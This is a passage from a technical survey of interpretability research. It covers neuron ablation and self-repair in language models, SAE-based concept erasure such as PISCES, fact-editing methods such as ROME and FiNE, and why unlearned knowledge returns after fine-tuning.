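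Damage can also affect too few inputs to show up in an average. If each feature in the six-feature layer is present on 1 percent of inputs, A's three features occur on only about 3 percent of inputs, so losing all three barely changes the layer's overall accuracy.

This problem complicated an early debate about image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated one unit at a time and compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity:

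selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A selectivity of 1 means the unit fires for only one class of image. In a network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from ablating a unit (0.095). In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. The researchers concluded that networks may not need selective units to perform well.

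A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that removing one unit did little damage on average, but it often did a lot of damage to a few classes. A unit's selectivity predicted this class-specific damage reasonably well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weaker link, an absolute correlation of about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy on any one class. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues reproduced the original result for single units, but when they ablated units cumulatively, their results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

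### Self-repair

In language models, the rest of the network often compensates for part of an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score of the model's top token. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered that score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't explain the compensation.

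Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. The repair was generally partial, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Changes in the normalization scale made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the rest, and they can do this without responding to damage. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron, reading the head's output, subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

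Ahmad and colleagues tested whether this mechanism could explain self-repair more generally. In four chat models, they found one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57 percent of the gap between the scores for "true" and "false". They changed the activations of these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the answer. A backup that switched on only after damage should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the components had contributions that changed roughly in proportion to the dose:

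contribution = baseline + γλ

For 52 of the components, γ was negative, so they worked against the signal from the main neurons, and their opposition shrank as that signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted most of the variation at doses between them. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is opposition that was already present. However, the experiment covered only one task, and the researchers chose components whose output directions promote or suppress words about truth.

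In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe backups as components that stay dormant until another component fails. They studied a well-known case in which GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. Mary's lead over John was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads lowered it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone. Gong and colleagues also prove that ablating one component at a time cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

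Ahmad and colleagues examined ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the main heads. Some of the "dormant" backups may therefore have been active all along. Under either account, a single ablation can badly understate a component's role.

Repair by later layers can also distort the comparison between two features in one output vector. The French-and-date neuron writes 4 units of date and 2 of French. If later layers restore 70 percent of the lost date signal and none of the French, ablating the neuron reduces date by 1.2 units and French by 2. French then looks like the neuron's main function, although the neuron wrote more date.

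### Whole neurons against smaller units

If neurons carry several features, removing something smaller than a neuron should do less unwanted damage. Several experiments support this, but most of them are biased against neurons.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. In a method called SHIFT, a person inspected the 67 SAE features that mattered most to the classifier and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. The researchers set these 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

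| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

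Ablation should reduce gender accuracy to 50 percent, which is chance. Ablating the neurons only reduced it to 73.2 percent, even though the researchers had chosen them using labels that SHIFT didn't use. They also tried to choose neurons by inspection but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

But the comparison is weak evidence about MLP neurons, because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they studied, including those of the residual stream and of the layers' outputs. Those coordinates aren't special directions, so ablating one removes a small part of many features at once. Arora and colleagues attributed part of neurons' poor performance in circuit comparisons to the same choice of coordinates. Marks and colleagues also set features to zero but neurons to their averages. The fixed number of 55 neurons is a lesser concern, because *Decoding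 Dark Matter* (2024) describes a follow-up that tried from 1 to 200 neurons, and they still did worse than SAE features.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) ablated MLP neurons in Gemma 2 models and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer for a fact. Removing SAE features from the residual stream after the MLP layer cut that probability by about 85 percent, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing neurons. Removing a single feature cut it by about 60 percent, roughly three times the effect of removing a single neuron.

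But the researchers removed the two kinds of unit in different ways. To remove a neuron, they set its activation to zero. To remove a feature, they replaced the model's whole activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, minus that feature, so the damage can include the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. Testing the full reconstruction as well would separate that error from the feature's own effect. The residual stream also contains what attention and all earlier layers wrote, whereas ablating a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution. Features taken from inside the MLP layer are a fairer match for neurons, and their effect was about 10 percent smaller than that of the residual-stream features. A larger drop on one fact also doesn't show that the ablation spared other facts.

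Single weights are an even smaller unit to ablate. In an appendix on failed methods in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make a very small model, Pythia-14M, forget how to write Python without harming its English. One version ablated the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on other text. Another ablated individual weights, ranked by the activation entering the weight times the activation after it. They call the second version "dramatically better" but give no figures, and both versions did worse than ordinary gradient-based training. The two versions also used different selection rules, so the advantage may not come from the size of the unit alone. Removing a single output weight removes one coordinate of v, which doesn't isolate a feature.

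Another approach is to ablate a neuron only some of the time. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different topics tended to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron. For each topic, they calculated the range

average − τ × standard deviation to average + τ × standard deviation

and ablated the neuron only when its activation fell inside it. A larger τ catches more of the topic but also more of everything else. Compared with ablating the neurons throughout, this reduced the damage to other topics by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in Llama 3.2 3B. These "neurons" were again coordinates of the models' hidden states, not units inside an MLP layer.

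Limiting ablation to a range of activations also doesn't split the output vector, because each ablation still removes all of av. For a neuron that writes French and date together, the method could leave texts with unusually high or low activations unchanged, but it would still remove both features from the rest. It should work better for gated neurons that use positive and negative activations for different purposes. Ablating Gemma's neuron 9005 only when its activation is negative would stop it from promoting "wasn't" and "until" without affecting its role in C code.

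### What a careful ablation should report

A report of an ablation should state the replacement value and whether the normalization scale was free to change, since either can alter the size and even the sign of the effect. It should also cover the effects on features that the experiment didn't target. For neuron 9005, that means testing on code as well as on sentences with "until". *SAEBench* (2025) similarly includes an automated version of SHIFT that removes SAE features tied to one label, such as gender, and measures accuracy on another, such as profession. To compare neurons with features, researchers should remove enough of each to do equal damage to the target and then compare the damage elsewhere.

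Random controls, like those Ait Hou and Hwa used in their test of word meanings, show how much of an ablation's effect would have come from removing any set of units of the same size. Good controls match the original ablation in more than the number of units. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the real set in damage, output shift, and depth. They scored how well their method ranked the known backup heads, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. The score was 0.94 when they removed the real set and averaged 0.40 when they removed the matched sets. Experiments on SAE features also need a control SAE with nearly random directions, like those Shi and colleagues describe.

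Finally, a report should give the effects of joint as well as single ablations. The difference between them is the interaction:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing one − effect of removing the other

A large positive value means that each neuron compensates when the other is removed. Testing every pair in one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 103 million ablations per text. The method that Gong and colleagues used for heads measures each component's effect with a known set of other components present and then with that set removed. For the same layer, this would take fewer than 29,000 ablations per text.

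## Editing one feature out of an output vector

Researchers can remove one feature without losing a neuron's other functions by editing the neuron's output vector instead of ablating the neuron. The edit changes the weights, so it persists and applies to every input.

### Removing part of a vector

In the layer with six features and four shared neurons, zero ablation of neuron A destroys AB, AC and AD. Suppose we instead change A's output vector from (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which deletes only the AB part. With the same threshold as before, the layer gives these results:

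| Present | Scores for AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | Left after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Nothing |
| AC | 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1 | AC |
| AD | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 | AD |
| AB and BC | 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 | BC at 2; AB, AC and BD at 1 |

The edit disables AB when it occurs alone and leaves AC and AD intact. But as the bottom row shows, AB remains at half its usual strength when AB and BC are both present, because neuron B also writes AB and fires twice as strongly in that case. Removing AB completely would require the same edit to B's output vector.

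The six feature directions in this layer are perpendicular, so deleting one leaves the others untouched. Overlapping directions make the edit less clean. Suppose that

v = 1.0 f₁ + 0.6 f₂

where f₁ and f₂ have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, and we want to remove f₁. We could project it out by subtracting (v · f₁) f₁, as Avrahamy and colleagues did with ROTATE's components, or we could subtract only 1.0 f₁.

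| Edit | Resulting vector | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 f₁ + 0.6 f₂ | 1.12 | 0.8 |
| Project out f₁ | −0.12 f₁ + 0.6 f₂ | 0 | 0.576 |
| Subtract 1.0 f₁ | 0.6 f₂ | 0.12 | 0.6 |

Most of the drop in the reading of f₂ comes from removing interference from f₁, which made up 0.2 of the original 0.8. Projection also takes the reading 4 percent below the 0.6 that the vector contains. Subtracting f₁ times its coefficient avoids this error, but the reading of f₁ is still 0.12 because f₂ points partly in its direction.

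The better edit depends on how later layers read the features. If they use plain dot products, only projection brings the reading of f₁ to zero. If their reading vectors correct for the overlap between features, they recover the coefficients, so subtraction removes f₁ exactly, while projection leaves it with a coefficient of −0.12. Both edits require the direction of f₁, but subtraction also requires its coefficient, which depends on the choice of dictionary.

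Projection lowers f₂ by a fraction equal to the squared cosine similarity between the two features' directions. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the reduction is typically about 0.02 percent. For a cosine of 0.5 it is 25 percent, so erasing a feature most affects those with nearby directions. With only two features, we could adjust the vector to get any pair of readings. But once the other features' directions span the whole space, any change to v alters the reading of at least one of them.

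### Erasing a concept with PISCES

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, used edits of this kind to erase whole concepts, such as Harry Potter or golf. Their method, PISCES, relies on SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP layers. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, so the researchers apply the SAE to each output vector separately. The encoder then gives the vector a coefficient for every direction in the dictionary. The method has four steps:

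1. **Choose the features.** For Greek culture, the researchers started from the tokens "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" and added similar ones, such as "Griechenland". They kept SAE directions with more than four of these tokens at the top or bottom of their vocabulary projection. A person then rejected directions that mixed in other concepts, such as one that promoted "Italians", "Egyptians" and "Greece". The researchers also dropped any direction whose removal clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.
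2. **Choose the output vectors.** For each feature, let M be its largest coefficient in any output vector. PISCES edits the vectors whose coefficient is at least τM, where τ is between 0.2 and 0.95.
3. **Reverse the feature.** PISCES sets the coefficient in those vectors to −μM, where μ is between 4 and 50.
4. **Rebuild the vector.** The decoder turns the changed coefficients back into an output vector, which replaces the original in the model.

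A lower τ selects more of the neurons that carry the concept, but it also means rebuilding more vectors. Each rebuilt vector differs slightly from the original even apart from the intended change, and these errors add up. Adding only the intended change to the original vector would avoid them.

Step 3 also has to account for gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. If a neuron's activation is usually negative on text about the concept, a negative coefficient would promote the concept. PISCES therefore checks the activation's most common sign on such text and flips the new coefficient if that sign is negative. An edited neuron will still promote the concept whenever its activation has the less common sign.

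PISCES does much more than remove a component, because it sets the feature to a large negative value. If M is 1 and μ is 4, the first feature in the example above goes from 1.0 to −4. The reading of f₂ then changes sign, falling to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. With a cosine of 0.02 instead of 0.2, it would fall only to 0.52. Strong edits therefore need feature directions that are much closer to perpendicular than mild edits do.

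An edited neuron can cancel contributions to the concept from unedited neurons and attention layers. The neuron also suppresses the concept on unrelated inputs that activate it, but this is often harmless because a word like "Hogwarts" was already unlikely there.

### What the edits removed and what they spared

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with four other methods by erasing 11 concepts from two chat models. RMU fine-tunes a model so that text about the concept produces scrambled internal representations, and ELM trains a small add-on to the weights. MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts. The researchers tried 100 settings of each method for every concept.

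They asked each edited model open-ended questions about the erased concept and about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the erased concept was Harry Potter. They then fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept that left out the answers, and repeated the questions. If the knowledge returns, the edit had only suppressed it. The table gives scores as percentages of the unedited model's score.

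| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B: AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
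| Llama 3.1 8B: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |

On Llama, the differences between PISCES and RMU before relearning are well within the margins of error, but clearly less of the erased knowledge returns after PISCES. On Gemma, PISCES also does less damage to knowledge of similar subjects than ELM, which erases about as much. MEMIT resists relearning as well as PISCES on Gemma, but it lowers the model's MMLU score by more than 40 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which were designed to change particular facts.

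PISCES can only remove what its SAE has captured. The researchers rated whether each selected feature matched the concept, and the edited model kept less accuracy on concepts with better matches (a correlation of −0.72 across the 11 concepts). The features selected for uranium were about nuclear matters in general, and the edited Gemma kept 37 percent of its accuracy on uranium. For golf, all nine features matched, and it kept only 4 percent. When asked which part of a golf course contains the cup, the edited model talked about the pocket of a pool table. Removing concepts with many selected features tended to lower MMLU scores more, probably because rebuilding errors accumulated.

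A later test suggests that the erasure is less thorough than it first looked. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) applied PISCES to eight of the same concepts and added multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25 percent. With the settings that worked best on multiple choice, Llama's accuracy on open questions fell from 74.5 to 5.3 percent, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 86.2 to 51.5 percent. The edited model could rarely produce the answers but could still often recognise them. These settings also cut its accuracy on open questions about similar subjects from 78.5 to 40 percent.

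These experiments show that SAE directions found in output vectors can be effective targets for edits. They don't show that the original vectors' components along those directions stored the knowledge, because reversing a feature can suppress knowledge stored elsewhere. A more direct test would set one component of one neuron's output vector to zero inside the running model and check the neuron's other functions. The ROTATE experiments come closest, but they tested the vectors at the model's input.

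### Rewriting facts in the output matrix

Most earlier weight edits were meant to replace one fact with another. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, analyse the formula behind ROME and MEMIT, which extends ROME to batches of edits spread over several layers. Let p be the list of a layer's activations when the model processes the subject of a fact. Let r be the vector that the layer has to add to its output to produce the new answer. ROME changes the output vector of every neuron i in the layer:

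vᵢ′ = vᵢ + qᵢ r, where q = C⁻¹p / (p · C⁻¹p)

The matrix C records how strongly each pair of neurons fires together on other inputs. All the output vectors move along the same direction r, by different amounts. On the edited fact, the changes add up to exactly r, because q · p = 1. On another fact, with activations p′, the layer's output changes by

(q · p′) r

Hu and colleagues call this the interference term. The edit leaves the other fact unchanged if q · p′ is 0 and applies to it in full if q · p′ is 1.

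The four neurons in the six-feature layer illustrate this if we treat the features as equally common facts. For AB, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). Spreading the edit equally over A and B gives q = (½, ½, 0, 0), so half of the edit spills over to each of AC, AD, BC and BD, and none to CD. ROME's formula gives q = (½, ½, −¼, −¼), which reduces the spillover to ¼ for each of the first four facts but gives CD a spillover of −½. The total squared spillover falls from 1 to ½, the lowest that any exact edit to the output vectors can achieve. It can't reach zero because four neurons can't have six independent activation patterns.

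In this example, an edit to one fact affects another because some of the same neurons fire for both, not because the neurons write in overlapping directions. Editing a neuron that fires for two facts can affect both, even if its output vector carries only one feature. Small spillovers may do no harm if later layers filter out weak signals, as the threshold in this example does.

AlphaEdit tries to prevent spillover by allowing only changes that leave the layer's output the same for a set of preserved facts. This requires q · p′ to be zero for each of those facts. In the six-feature example, the other five activation patterns span all four dimensions, so q must be zero and no edit is possible. A real layer has thousands of neurons and therefore more dimensions, but protecting more knowledge leaves fewer of them available for edits.

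Repeated edits make spillover worse because every edit adds its own interference to all the other facts. Hu and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT severely damage a model after dozens or hundreds of consecutive edits, and argue that the interference grows linearly with the number of edits. If the individual effects pointed in random directions, the interference would typically grow with the square root of that number instead. In that case, 1,000 edits of equal size with a spillover of 0.02 each would add up to about 0.6 of a full edit, which would still be enough to change many answers.

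### How much facts overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues measured q · p′ for all pairs among 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some larger ones. Within a model family, the values were generally more concentrated around zero in larger models. The researchers conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

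The value for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. The pair "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00 in GPT-J.

The overlap in these pairs may simply come from shared spelling, without superposition. GPT-J's first MLP layer receives only the embedding of the current token. Both names in each pair end in the same characters, so the layer may receive identical input at the last token. The broader results are also ambiguous. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for 128 perpendicular activation patterns, so any overlap among them could reflect related facts, chance, or pressure from all the other knowledge in the model. The formula does show that overlap spreads edits, whatever its cause.

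Fine-tuning can spread damage in a similar way. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, made models forget certain entities and tested them on others with strongly overlapping internal representations. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and scores for these other entities fell by an average of 0.331, compared with only 0.052 after the models forgot an equal number of random entities. The comparison doesn't control for how thoroughly the models forgot the two groups, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

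### Edits to a few neurons

ROME changes every output vector in a layer, so its problems may not show that neurons are poor units for editing. Methods that change only a few vectors have had mixed results. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues introduced knowledge neurons, the neurons that contribute most to a fact according to a gradient-based measure. To edit the fact, their method adds scaled word embeddings to those neurons' output vectors.

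Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, compared this method with their own, called FiNE. To replace an answer, FiNE first scores each neuron's direct contribution to the old one:

contribution = a × (u · v)

where a is the neuron's activation, v is its output vector and u is the unembedding direction of the old answer's token. For each fact, FiNE selects about 20 neurons, leaving out the last few layers. It then learns a separate change to each of their output vectors by training the model to give the new answer. The training also penalizes changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt and repetition of the new answer.

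The results below are for Llama 3 8B on a set of invented facts. The unedited model scored 23.1 percent on the new answers.

| Method | New answer given | Also given when the subject has another name | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 17.1% | 18.1% | 82.6% |
| ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| MEMIT | 99.1% | 72.6% | 39.5% |
| FiNE | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
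| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

The knowledge neurons method preserved other facts mainly because its edits had little effect. FiNE changed the target fact reliably and left most other facts about the subject alone, although the edited model's text became more repetitive. In one example with Llama 2, the researchers changed the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher. After the ROME edit, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic, while after the FiNE edit it still gave Seattle.

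Editing randomly chosen neurons worked almost as well in this model, as the bottom row of the table shows, which weakens the case that FiNE finds where a fact is stored. Much of FiNE's advantage over ROME must therefore come from making small, trained changes to a few vectors. The choice of neurons mattered more in GPT-J, where using random ones lowered the success rate from 99.8 to 85.6 percent.

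The test also barely measures how editing affects the neurons' other functions. More than 99 percent of its questions about unrelated facts asked about a different fact for the same subject. To change the actor Pooja Hegde's citizenship from India to Terengganu, FiNE selected Llama 3 neurons that promote "India" and "Indian". Those neurons presumably fire for many other people and places, and the edited vectors add the same change each time. Pan and colleagues' results therefore show that editing a few neurons can spare other facts about one subject, but they hardly test for the damage we would expect if the edited vectors carry several features.

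### Why erased features come back

Editing a feature out of some output vectors leaves it in other parts of the model. In the six-feature layer, neurons A and B still fire for AB after the edit, and B still writes it. Doubling B's AB weight would bring the feature back, but it would also produce a false AB whenever BC or BD occurred alone. Restoring the part deleted from A's output vector would bring the feature back without those false readings. Further training could therefore favour the original arrangement even with no record of it.

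In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found this kind of return in small two-layer networks. Each network had to recognise several clauses, such as "inputs 3, 7, 9 and 12 are all on", and they could see from its weights which neurons encoded each clause. They used three methods to erase a clause. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong. The task-vector method strengthens the clause in a copy of the network, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a network to imitate the original on data without the clause.

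The researchers then fine-tuned the erased networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training data). They counted a network as recovered once it recognised at least 80 percent of the examples of the erased clause.

| Erasure method | Recovered after training on the erased clause | Recovered after training on all clauses | Recovered after training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% | 46% |
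| Task vector | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column is the surprising one because those networks recovered the clause even though they were given no examples of it. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had barely changed the direction of the weights that encoded the clause. Distillation had produced an almost entirely different encoding, which is probably why the clause was harder to recover.

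Kodama and colleagues also checked how the weights moved during recovery after task-vector erasure. On average, 91 to 100 percent of the movement lay along the same line as the erasure. Random movement would average about 42 percent for a clause with four inputs. This is strong evidence that training on other clauses restored the old encoding rather than disturbing the weights at random. However, the networks had only one output, so the result concerns the neurons' input weights and doesn't show what happens to output vectors that carry several features.

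Suslik and colleagues found that reading weights matter in language models too. They grouped neurons with a version of Shafran and colleagues' factorization method, then projected each concept's directions out of the groups' output vectors and the matching input directions out of their reading weights. Editing only the reading weights tended to erase more than editing only the output vectors. A neuron that no longer detects a concept can't write anything about it, but its output vector still carries the feature, so the researchers edited both.

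Token embeddings are another place where knowledge survives. They enter the residual stream before any MLP layer, so edits to output vectors don't touch them. The researchers' method for editing them, EMBER, factorizes the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share. For Harry Potter, it subtracts the directions related to the books from the embeddings of tokens such as "Hogwarts":

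new embedding = old embedding − δ × (the part along the concept's directions)

The researchers tried values of δ from 0.5 to 200. They changed at most 174 token embeddings per concept, about 0.14 percent of Llama's vocabulary. These edits alone lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on 18 concepts from 84.4 to 45.8 percent. Adding random changes of comparable size to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9 percent, so the direction of the edit mattered.

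Combining embedding edits with other methods reduced how much Llama relearned. CRISP, in the table below, fine-tunes a model to suppress SAE features related to the concept.

| Method | Multiple-choice accuracy after erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and embedding edits | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and embedding edits | 26.9% | 52% |
| Neuron-group edits and embedding edits | 29.1% | 35% |

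The problem is clearest with RMU. Accuracy after erasure was already below the 25 percent expected from guessing, but fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. Embedding edits hardly changed accuracy after erasure, but they lowered accuracy after fine-tuning by 23 points.

These edits may partly work by blocking access to knowledge that remains in later layers. A model that no longer recognises "Hogwarts" can't retrieve its stored information about the school, even if the relevant output vectors are intact. The edits can be quite selective. After the researchers erased Harry Potter from Gemma, it could still answer a question about Prince Harry. But tokens used almost only for the erased concept often led to incoherent answers.

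Suslik and colleagues left the unembedding matrix alone because even small changes to it badly damaged the models' text. In Gemma, this matrix is identical to the embedding matrix before editing, so anyone with access to the edited weights could use it to restore the original embeddings.
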